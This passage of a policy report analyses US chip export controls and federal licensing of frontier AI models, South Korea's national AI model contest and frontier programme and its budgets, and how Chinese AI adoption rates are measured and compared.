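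The mission fits neither label exactly. It uses large models and a great deal of compute, but its purpose is to apply them to science, which is also one of the six fields of AI Plus.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies need a licence to sell restricted chips there, so what China can buy depends on how the department handles applications. Its approach has changed several times under President Trump.

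In April 2025 the department began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it had agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December the president said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule put this into effect by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of that class. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, show that American buyers do not face delays, and ship no more than half as many to China as they supply to the United States. The rule left Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips under the presumption of refusal, and the controls on advanced chipmaking machines stayed in place.

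The Trump administration chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to limit chip sales to most countries and control the export of advanced models' weights.

The Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that the administration had "yet to make major revisions" to the chip controls it inherited. This is fair for the framework as a whole, but it leaves out the January rule, which made it possible for China to get a class of chip that Washington had previously withheld. The Action Plan, by contrast, recommended checking the physical location of advanced chips to catch smuggling and placing new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

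JPMorganChase gives two reasons for the loosening. China's hold on critical minerals made Washington reluctant to provoke it, and AI companies argued that lost sales would deprive them of the revenue they needed to stay ahead. The bank concludes that American policy no longer rests on a single governing assumption. That conclusion is in tension with the same report's claim that the United States is betting on frontier capability. The claim describes American companies better than the government, which is competing with China but has licensed the sale of a strong chip to it.

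### Federal control over new models

In 2025 the White House wanted the government to interfere less with AI developers. That began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's skill at finding software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

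Developers of such models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several gaps: developers could decline to take part, the order did not define a covered model, and it provided no new money. Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

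On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

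The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had given it only verbal evidence. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

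Other lawyers found the order's legal basis unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog reduces the issue to whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to have the order struck down.

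The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June but released it to a small group of partners instead, and got approval for a broad launch in early July.

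Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps add up to a licensing system. He writes that officials set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and approve its general release, and that the action against Anthropic shows other developers what could happen if they refuse. Congress has passed no law for any of this. Conner thinks a president may sometimes need this power, but he worries more about its secrecy, because a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without giving a reason. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). When Conner returned to the subject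 in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare, it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies in it may share models with foreign governments.

This view has support on the right as well as among the president's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The order's explicit disclaimer counts against this view, as does a narrower reading that Mayer Brown considers possible, in which officials wanted to contain the hacking abilities of particular models and did not claim authority over AI models in general.

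The word "licensing" is literally correct for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since the letter required a licence. Applying it to the rest of the industry is an inference, based mainly on OpenAI's compliance. It is a reasonable one, because OpenAI said publicly that it had wanted a wider launch, but outsiders cannot test it while the framework stays secret.

The episode also suggests that American policy only partly fits the description "frontier-first". Officials treated the strongest models as strategic assets, as a frontier-first policy would, but then kept them from customers for 19 days in one case and about two weeks in the other. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a government that opposes regulation in principle but intervenes company by company. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, conclude that the White House has departed from its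 own plan and added to market uncertainty.

### Private money and its risks

JPMorganChase's analysts estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and expect the figure to rise. The Stanford total for private investment that year is much lower, but it leaves out what large firms such as Microsoft spend on their own data centres. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Neither total is all for AI; Amazon's, for example, also covers warehouses.

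A government that leaves AI financing to investors also depends on their confidence. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that high valuations let companies such as OpenAI raise money long before their revenue would justify it. That money pays for data centres, whose construction supports the wider economy. If investors lose confidence, each of these effects can reverse. CSIS calculates that US economic growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% without spending on information-processing equipment and software. This figure probably overstates the dependence, since some of that capital and labour would have gone to other uses, but it shows how much of the growth came from one kind of spending.

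CSIS also warns that the United States is committing itself to a single approach that depends on high-end chips, enormous data centres and models that keep improving with scale. If that approach disappoints, much of the investment will have few other uses. In China, subsidised competition has reduced profits, which fell by a third in the electric car industry between 2017 and 2024.

In May 2026 JPMorganChase found that concerns about a bubble in AI spending persisted, and that the productivity gains that the investment case depends on had not yet appeared across the economy. Investors in American AI expect those gains soon and think this justifies spending on a historic scale. They can also point out, as CSIS does, that investing in frontier technology has worked for the United States before and that its deep capital markets can provide long-term financing for data centres.

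Companies are looking for new sources of finance. In August Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to create platforms that would let investors treat computing equipment as an asset class. If the platforms go ahead, more people will share the cost of the build-out, and the losses if demand for compute falls short.

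## South Korea's attempt to build its own models and apply them in industry

The South Korean government wants Korean AI models that come close to the world's best, an aim it calls sovereign AI. It also wants factories and public offices to use AI throughout their work, which it calls AX.

Sovereign AI means models, data and computing that a country controls itself, so that it does not depend on foreign suppliers. AX, short for "AI transformation", is the South Korean term for reorganising firms and public services around AI. A country can have either without the other. For example, a shipyard could run its welding robots on an American model, or a laboratory could train a Korean model that nobody used. South Korean officials treat the two as one project. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, told parliament in October 2026 that the national model project was meant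 to expand AI in industry and the public sector, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

South Korea's declared goal is to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Officials have defined this goal in several ways. The government's contest for a national model began with a target of 95% of the performance of leading global models. By August 2026 the stated ambition was to challenge for second place in the world (헤럴드경제 미주판, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’*, 2026). In its 2027 research budget, the government aims for first place in physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles. Korean language models are still far from the 95% target. In November the best Korean model scored about three-quarters as high as the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index.

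### The contest for a national model

The science ministry announced the contest in June 2025 and chose five teams that August: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Teams receive computing power, and the ministry tests their models in stages, eliminating the weakest and concentrating the chips on the rest. In the second half of 2026, each remaining team can use about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Renting that many for six months would cost about 40 billion won, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

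In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry removed NC AI because of its score and Naver because its model used trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The weights were in the image encoder, the component that converts pictures into a form a language model can process. Naver replied that the encoder was replaceable and that the core of the model was its own, but the ministry expected teams to train their own weights from scratch. The head of another Korean AI company also accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu, but apologised after Upstage opened its training records.

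The ministry's rule makes sense as a test of skill, because a team that has trained every part of a model has shown that it can do so again. The rule is less useful as a test of independence, since Alibaba could not take back the encoder once Naver had downloaded it.

Another start-up, Motif Technologies, then joined through an additional call for entrants, according to 정 (2026), in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*. Four teams therefore entered the second round, and the ministry announced the result on 18 August:

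| Part of the score | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert judges | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif was eliminated although its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The company filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry defended its weighting. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said that Motif had proved its technology was world-class but that judges had rated its model somewhat lower for usability.

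Some critics suspected teams of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to the kinds of question used in public tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation, so the suspicion did not affect the scores. The ministry also recruited members of the public as judges. About 1,400 applied and 185 took part, but their ten points did not change the outcome.

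The scoring system explains how the leader on the best-known index could finish last. That index counted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and all the benchmarks together separated the top and bottom teams by four points. Experts and users awarded the other 60 points. The teams had expected this, and before the evaluation they were publishing service demonstrations and stressing industrial use, according to *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력* (서, 2026). The contest was intended to produce a model close to the frontier, but it had come to depend largely on usefulness to Korean firms.

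Either aim is reasonable, but the ministry's choice meant removing Motif, a team that apparently none of the three with state support had overtaken by November. The best Korean score that month was 47, the same score Motif had reached in August.

By September the government was reviewing the whole project, on which it had spent 200 billion won, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). Bae had already said that the project's evaluation system was lagging behind global standards. The ministry decided to continue the project but postponed the choice of two finalists from the end of 2026 to February 2027. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing.

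### The frontier programme

The ministry is also starting a separate and much larger programme called Frontier AI. Bae told parliament that the idea was his own and not an instruction from the president. The case for it is that the contest spreads chips too thinly. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) reports that Ryu asked companies and experts whether the existing teams could close the gap with leading models if the state gave them more chips. They broadly agreed that South Korea needed to concentrate its resources instead.

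Under the new programme the state would invest about 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion, and support the chosen developer with more than 10,000 chips, ten times what a contest team gets. The government hopes private investors will add 11 trillion won. Ryu called parity with the richest American companies an unrealistic goal. The target is to come close to China's best models, a level he thinks would be good enough to solve a great many problems.

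The ministry first planned to give this work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament that giving so many chips to particular companies would have looked like favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The ministry therefore chose an open call and replaced the grant with an equity investment. The state will own a share of whatever it pays for, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank must review the deal. Start-ups and companies that never entered the contest may apply. The finalists may get some advantage, but Ryu does not want concern for them to distort the choice.

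Much is still undecided. In October Ryu could not say whether the government would create a special company for the purpose, how it would choose the lead firm or whether it would allow foreign investors. The ministry planned to invite bids as soon as parliament passed the budget, which it did on 2 December, and to choose a bidder around February.

Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, objected that the ministry had produced no planning document for a project of this size. He also asked whether officials would press companies to supply the 11 trillion won. The question is fair. The sum is roughly eight times Stanford's figure for private AI investment in South Korea in 2025, though that figure is incomplete. Few Korean investors other than the big conglomerates could provide so much, and the conglomerates depend on the government's goodwill in many other matters.

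Han Dong-hoon, an independent member, rejected the explanation that the world had changed since 2025. He wrote that American and Chinese AI were already advancing then and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

### Where the money goes

The science ministry's AI budget rises from about 5.1 trillion won in 2026 to 9.4 trillion in 2027. Parliament kept the total that the ministry had proposed in September, when 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reported this breakdown:

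| Purpose | 2027, trillion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier models and related technology | 5.59 | 59% |
| AI services and their use | 1.86 | 20% |
| "Inclusive AI society", including universities and a global AI hub | 1.17 | 12% |
| Data centres, physical AI and AI chips | 0.80 | 8% |

The largest item is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin-generation chips. Another 800 billion won is for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality training data, and 25 billion won is to train specialists. The three items total 4.675 trillion won, which Korean newspapers round to 4.6 or 4.7 trillion when they describe the frontier programme.

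Measured by funding, the ministry puts models first, which is surprising given how much South Korean officials talk about factories. But the model category also includes tools to defend against cyberattacks and small, efficient models that run on a device. And the ministry has only 57% of the government's AI money. Other ministries have the remaining 7 trillion won or so, and those responsible for industry and small businesses work more closely with manufacturers.

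The government can afford the increase because the country's chipmakers are doing well. Tax revenue from the semiconductor boom helped raise the state budget by 13.3%, to 825 trillion won, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). American demand for memory chips therefore helps pay for the Korean effort to catch up with American models. A fall in that demand would reduce both Korean exports and the money the government has for its own models.

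In addition to its ordinary AI budget, South Korea has two large funds that cover much more than AI. The National Growth Fund is a plan to put 150 trillion won of public and private money into advanced industries over five years. A new Future Response Fund may spend 39 trillion won in 2027, after parliament cut the government's proposal by 6.4 trillion. It also pays for programmes for young people and for regions outside the capital (김, 2026, *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*).

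Chips constrain South Korea as much as money does. In October 2025 Nvidia promised the country more than 260,000 chips. Up to 50,000 were for the government and the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, so private companies will decide how to use most of them. That month a consortium led by Samsung SDS bid to build a national AI computing centre at Haenam in the south-west.

### Putting AI to work

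The industry ministry runs the main programme for factories. In September 2025 it formed the M.AX Alliance (short for manufacturing AX), which brings together about 1,000 manufacturers, AI developers and research bodies. The alliance's factory projects put AI into working production lines, and the ministry wants more than 500 of these "AI factories" by 2030. Like China's target of 1,000 industrial agents, this target measures the number of projects rather than their results.

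The science ministry's budget for data centres, physical AI and chips will more than double in 2027, from 298 billion won. Part of the money is for general-purpose physical AI models for manufacturing and defence, which developers could adapt to different machines as they now adapt language models to different kinds of text. The budget also covers Korean-made data-centre equipment and test sites where suppliers can prove their products before exporting them.

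The 2027 research budget for all ministries includes 4 trillion won for AI, according to 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. This covers physical AI and AX in manufacturing and other fields. It overlaps with the science ministry's 9.4 trillion won, so the two figures should not be added together.

The government has budgeted 250 billion won for "AI for All", which will offer the public a free chatbot and specialised agents that run on Korean models. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT are due to launch it in December 2026. The ministry expects the budget to cover the rental of about 2,000 B200 chips, enough to serve 10 million users a day. The service would bring Korean models users that their developers have struggled to win from ChatGPT.

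The government has had more trouble building AI services itself. In July 2026 the science ministry set up a unit to develop them with its own staff. It advertised 26 specialist posts, selected 11 people and expects only seven to start, according to the Korean news site inews24. The normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won a year, while AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of about 107 million in early 2025. Parliament's budget office has warned that the unit's work may duplicate AI for All, which resembles an "AI secretary" that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao.

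Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, argues that the government should buy AI services from Korean companies, and that public chatbots built by officials take business from private firms (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). A young AI firm may have a good product but no record of deliveries, and customers hesitate to be the first, so Ko wants the government to take that role. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korean IT services association is more concerned about small manufacturers, most of which cannot afford to develop and run an AI system. Chae wants the state to help them use existing services through the programmes that already pay for smart factories and automation.

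### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, came into force on 22 January 2026 and both supports and regulates the industry. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label realistic artificial images, sound and video. Providers of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending must also manage risks, keep records, arrange human supervision and be able to explain results. Developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of compute must assess and reduce safety risks. Some foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

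The maximum fine is 30 million won, a small sum for a large company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Start-ups objected mainly to uncertainty, because a small firm may not know whether its product is "high-impact" or how to label text that a person and a model wrote together. Civil society groups objected that the act protects people too little. It protects "users", but in many cases the user is a hospital or an employer, and the patient or job applicant whom the AI assesses has weaker rights. These groups also wanted the act to ban the most dangerous uses, which it does not do.

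The act applies to both Korean and foreign models, so it does little to favour a national model over an imported one. Its strictest duties apply to AI used in sensitive areas, and a system that detects faults on an assembly line faces far fewer of them than a program that screens job applicants. The lighter duties on factory systems suit the government, which wants to apply AI in factories first.

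### What to learn from China

Few Koreans argue for copying AI Plus as a whole, but one suggestion is that Korean companies work within it. Speakers at a Seoul seminar on China's Two Sessions advised companies to localise in China, cooperate on technology and join Chinese industrial networks, according to The Asia Business Daily. Chinese state media co-hosted the event, which may explain the emphasis on closer ties, though an adviser from South Korea's trade promotion agency also recommended spreading production and supply chains across more countries.

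Even so, much of what Korean industry asks of its government resembles AI Plus. South Korea is a leading producer of chips, cars, ships and batteries, and Ko considers its firms' manufacturing knowledge the best available source of an advantage in AI. Foreign model developers cannot easily get this knowledge because it is held by engineers and in production-line records. To use it, universities and manufacturers would have to test physical AI on working production lines and jointly solve problems in assembly and inspection.

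Many firms cannot do this alone. Small and medium-sized manufacturers lack specialists, data and money to invest, as Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, points out. They are also reluctant to share records that might reveal trade secrets to a competitor. The state can help by creating early demand and providing standard contracts and secure systems for sharing data. China already does much of this through its lists of scenarios, pilot bases and state-owned customers. If China's support works, Korean factories will face stronger competitors. Seoul should therefore put its money and attention into industrial use before Korean manufacturers lose their lead.

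The weak point in this argument is that the South Korean government has less power over industry than the Chinese state does. Beijing can often order a state-owned steelmaker to open its plant to AI developers. South Korea's big shipyards and chip factories belong to private conglomerates, which will share data only if they see a benefit. The government has to persuade them, and it can still buy services, subsidise trials and write template contracts.

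The argument for industrial use also does not settle whose model the factories should run. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University has summed up the main criticism of the national project by asking why South Korea should not just use an American or Chinese model. American models perform better, and Chinese open-weight models are cheap.

Defenders of a national model respond that South Korea should not depend on foreign ones. They expect AI to become very important to the economy and defence, and Bae thinks this could greatly widen the gap between countries with frontier models and those without. Ryu describes a Korean model as a strategic asset for national security. A country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them through a decision it has no part in, as Anthropic's foreign customers found after the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026. South Korea already has firms that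 can train large models, so it could build a good substitute if it spent enough.

The June order strengthens the premise that South Korea could lose access to foreign models, but only for closed models. No government can switch off an open-weight model that a Korean company has already downloaded, and the best Chinese ones are well ahead of anything South Korea has built. To justify the cost of a national model, its defenders also have to show that Chinese developers might stop publishing their best work, or that Korean institutions could not trust Chinese models with sensitive tasks. Both are plausible, and they suggest aiming for a Korean model good enough for defence, government and critical industries if the alternatives became unavailable, which is a more modest goal than a place among the top three.

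### Whether a middle-sized country can do both

The objection to pursuing everything at once is that South Korea will do none of it well. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, applies this objection to the two model programmes. He doubts that the contest needs to continue, because companies and public bodies will prefer the frontier programme's model to the contest winners' if that programme succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the ministry to say what the frontier model is for and how long it will take, and warns against paying twice for the same datasets.

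Bae replies that industry does not always need a huge frontier model, and that the contest's smaller models can offer the cost, speed, security and specialisation that a factory's task requires. This is a good reason to have small models but a weaker reason to hold a national contest for them, since a company can also make a specialised model by adapting an open one.

A better defence of the contest is that it costs little compared with the frontier programme. At the current rate, renting chips for two finalists would cost about 160 billion won a year, less than 4% of the state's planned investment in that programme. Ending the contest would save little and could waste the experience the teams have gained.

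The bigger choice is how to divide spending between models and industry. The science ministry plans to spend 5.6 trillion won on models and related technology in 2027, and less than half as much on AI services, data centres, physical AI and chips combined. Some of the model spending will also help industry, because factories can use the models and researchers may be able to share the chips. This benefit depends on access, and Ko wants the ministry to publish its chip allocation rules early and reserve some chips for small companies and universities. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, fears that a government in a hurry for results will give most of the money to large firms and institutes.

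Skilled people will be harder to find than money. The frontier developer, the contest teams, the M.AX factories and the ministry's own unit all need engineers with similar skills. Ko proposes bringing back retired AI experts as mentors for universities and small firms, because training new ones takes years. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the technical university KAIST who heads a national AI research hub, asks the government to keep supporting students and young researchers while it tries to catch up, since they will develop whatever comes after today's models.

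## What the adoption figures measure

Two official Chinese figures from 2026 seem to contradict each other. The state planning agency, the NDRC, puts the penetration rate of AI in key industries above 80%, while the industry ministry reports that just over 30% of larger manufacturing firms use AI.

A penetration rate is the share of some group that uses a technology. The group can be industries, firms, people, devices or tasks, and "use" can mean anything from a single trial to daily dependence. Two rates are comparable only if they share the same group and definition of use, and here the group almost certainly differs.

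### Above 80% and just over 30%

On 1 December, Xinhua attributed the higher figure to the NDRC without defining it. Six days later, the People's Daily article *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026) repeated the figure and added that 20 industries, including steel, cars and pharmaceuticals, had built more than 1,000 application scenarios. This suggests that the commission counts industries, or uses of AI within them. The figure could also be the share of firms in a few advanced industries, but it cannot be the share of all larger manufacturers, because that would contradict the ministry's figure. Outsiders cannot check what it measures because the commission has not explained which industries are "key" or how much AI an industry needs to qualify.

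The ministry's figure is clearer, although officials have described the group it covers slightly differently from one statement to the next. In March the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that more than 30% of large-scale industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). A ministry official gave the same figure for industrial firms in July, according to 和 (2026) in *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%*. By late August Xinhua was applying it to manufacturers, a narrower group because "industry" in Chinese statistics also covers mining and utilities.

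"Large-scale" is a misleading translation, because the threshold is annual revenue of 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) and the group includes many firms that other countries would call small. The published rate also shows little about growth, because it was "more than 30%" for both December 2025 and September 2026. In October, the statistics bureau said the rate had risen steadily but gave no number, according to CCTV.

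Other rates are cited alongside these two. The Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) reports three of the manufacturing rates below together, which makes them easy to confuse.

| What the rate describes | Group | Level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "key industries" | Undefined | Above 80% |
| AI in the top tier of smart factories | Business scenarios in those factories | Above 70% |
| Generative AI among the public | People | Above 50% |
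| AI in "key scenarios" of larger manufacturers | Probably scenarios | 34.2% |
| AI in larger manufacturers | Firms | Above 30% |
| Large AI models in larger manufacturers | Firms | 10.6% |

The 70% in the second row applies to very few factories. The first batch of top-tier factories had 15 members, including the state oil company Sinopec's Zhenhai refinery, according to Xinhua. By contrast, China has more than 56,000 basic-level smart factories, according to the statistics bureau, as reported in 第一财经's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026).

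About half of the small and medium-sized firms in the survey described earlier used AI, but most of those users were still trying it out. Ignoring the definitions of adoption would also make smaller firms seem more likely than larger ones to use AI.

### One economy, three rates

An invented example shows how much such rates can differ. An economy has ten industries with ten firms each, and every firm performs 20 tasks. Four firms use AI in each of six industries, three do in each of two others, and none do in the last two. Each firm that uses AI uses it for three tasks, such as writing advertisements, checking invoices and answering customers.

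| Group | Members using AI | Penetration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Firms | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Tasks | 90 of 2,000 | 4.5% |

All three rates are correct, and an official could truthfully announce any of them.

The three rates also respond to different kinds of progress. If one firm in each of the two remaining industries buys a chatbot for a single task, the rate by industry rises to 100%, the rate by firm to 32% and the rate by task to 4.6%. If the original 30 firms instead double their use from three tasks to six, the rate by task doubles to 9% and the other two don't change, although this would probably raise output far more.

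Firm size also complicates the figures. If the 30 firms are the largest in the economy and employ 70% of its workers, then 70% of workers have an employer that uses AI, even if most of them never use it themselves.

The example shows that the NDRC's figure and the ministry's can both be true, and that neither indicates how much of the country's work involves AI. It does not prove that the NDRC counts industries this way.

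### What the 70% and 90% goals refer to

The State Council's 70% and 90% goals for smart devices and AI agents are also penetration rates. The Chinese text uses the same phrase for both years, 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, which means roughly the rate at which new-generation smart devices, agents and the like are in use. CSET's English version translates the rate as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030.

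CSET's translation also omits the character 等 ("and the like"), which another English translation renders as "applications such as". This matters a little because the Chinese list is open-ended, so officials could count other products towards the goal.

More seriously, the State Council does not say what the 70% is a share of. For phones, it could be the share of new phones that run AI, the share of all phones in use that do, or the share of people who own a phone that runs AI. The first would reach 70% soonest, since people keep old phones for years. Agent adoption is even harder to measure because there is no obvious total to compare it with. Officials could count the firms that run an agent, the people who have tried one, or the tasks that agents complete. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the government has given no guidance on how it will measure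 penetration.

Commentators have interpreted the 2027 goal in different ways. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* explains it as AI becoming a daily necessity "for over 70% of people in China". The United States Studies Centre describes it as integrating devices and agents across key sectors. The misreading in American Affairs may come from the layout of the document, which puts the goal of integrating AI with the six fields immediately before the percentage. The short official summary in China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) correctly applies the rate to devices and agents.

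How ambitious the goal is depends on which group the 70% covers. If it referred to larger manufacturers, China would have to more than double their current adoption rate by 2027. If it refers to new phones and computers, device makers could make most of the required increase by adding AI features to their next models, whether or not buyers use those features.

Local governments have adopted the goal without solving the measurement problem. In December 2025, Chongqing's AI Plus action plan set a target of above 70% adoption of devices and agents for 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and above 80% for 2027. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) then adopted the national target of 90% for 2030. It gives 2025 starting values for most of its indicators, including 392 AI companies and 85 high-quality datasets, but only a dash for devices and agents. The city promises to set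 up a system for monitoring key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements.

Chongqing set a target for 2026 and seven months later had no published baseline for it. Unless Beijing defines adoption, local governments can choose whichever measure gives the highest number, and their results will not combine into a national rate.

### Surveys that compare China and the United States

CSIS compared three international surveys that each put the same question to people in both countries, and found that they contradict one another. The surveys are from 2024 and 2025 and are now out of date, but they show how much the results depend on the question asked.

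| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations | "Using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Survey respondents in Greater China and North America | Regular use that includes work | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people | Any use of AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

In a survey for SAS, an American software company, Chinese organisations were well ahead in "using" the technology, but American organisations were slightly ahead in "fully implementing" it. These results are compatible because "using" includes firms where one department is experimenting.

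The breakdown of McKinsey's totals suggests that they are shares of individual respondents, although CSIS treats them as shares of firms at one point. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI regularly for work only and 31% used it both for work and in private, which adds up to the 56%. In North America the figures were 15% and 42%, which add up to 57%. On this reading, use at work was about equal in the two regions, and private use was considerably higher in North America. The regions are also wider than the two countries, since Greater China normally includes Hong Kong and Taiwan.

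Microsoft estimates that a clearly larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, but China has far more users in total. CSIS calculates that these rates imply 57.9 million users in the United States and 150.4 million in China.

Microsoft's total for China is hard to reconcile with China's own statistics. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) reports about 250 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, or about 18% of the population. By mid-2026 the official number had passed 700 million, more than half the population, according to the People's Daily. Growth in use cannot explain the gap, because the official count for 2024 is higher than Microsoft's for a year later.

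The two figures for China probably differ because they were produced by different methods. Microsoft estimated AI use from data collected by its own products, adjusted for other devices, rather than by asking people. This could easily miss people who use Chinese services on their phones. An official count could be too high if it includes everyone who has opened a chatbot once. Each estimate may be reasonable given its method, but comparing the official Chinese rate with Microsoft's American rate would show a huge Chinese lead caused only by the difference in method.

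National business surveys are no easier to compare. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses of all sizes, in every sector, whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. China's 30% figure excludes the smallest factories and all service firms, and the ministry has not said how recent the use must be. A gap between the two rates could therefore come entirely from which firms are counted.

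The 91% figure for ChatGPT in South Korea covers only people who already use AI apps. It measures ChatGPT's dominance among those users, and it could stay the same even if their number doubled.

### How deeply firms use AI

Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI count a marketing assistant the same as a system that runs a furnace. In China, uses outside core production seem to be more common. According to Zhang Xiaoyan, deputy director of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a government research institute, traditional manufacturers use AI mainly in research and development, services and marketing, and have not yet made a systematic breakthrough in core production (Xinhua, *China to empower traditional industries with AI in more balanced way*, 2026). Some leading companies are well advanced, but many small and medium-sized firms lack the money, skilled people and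 technology to follow.

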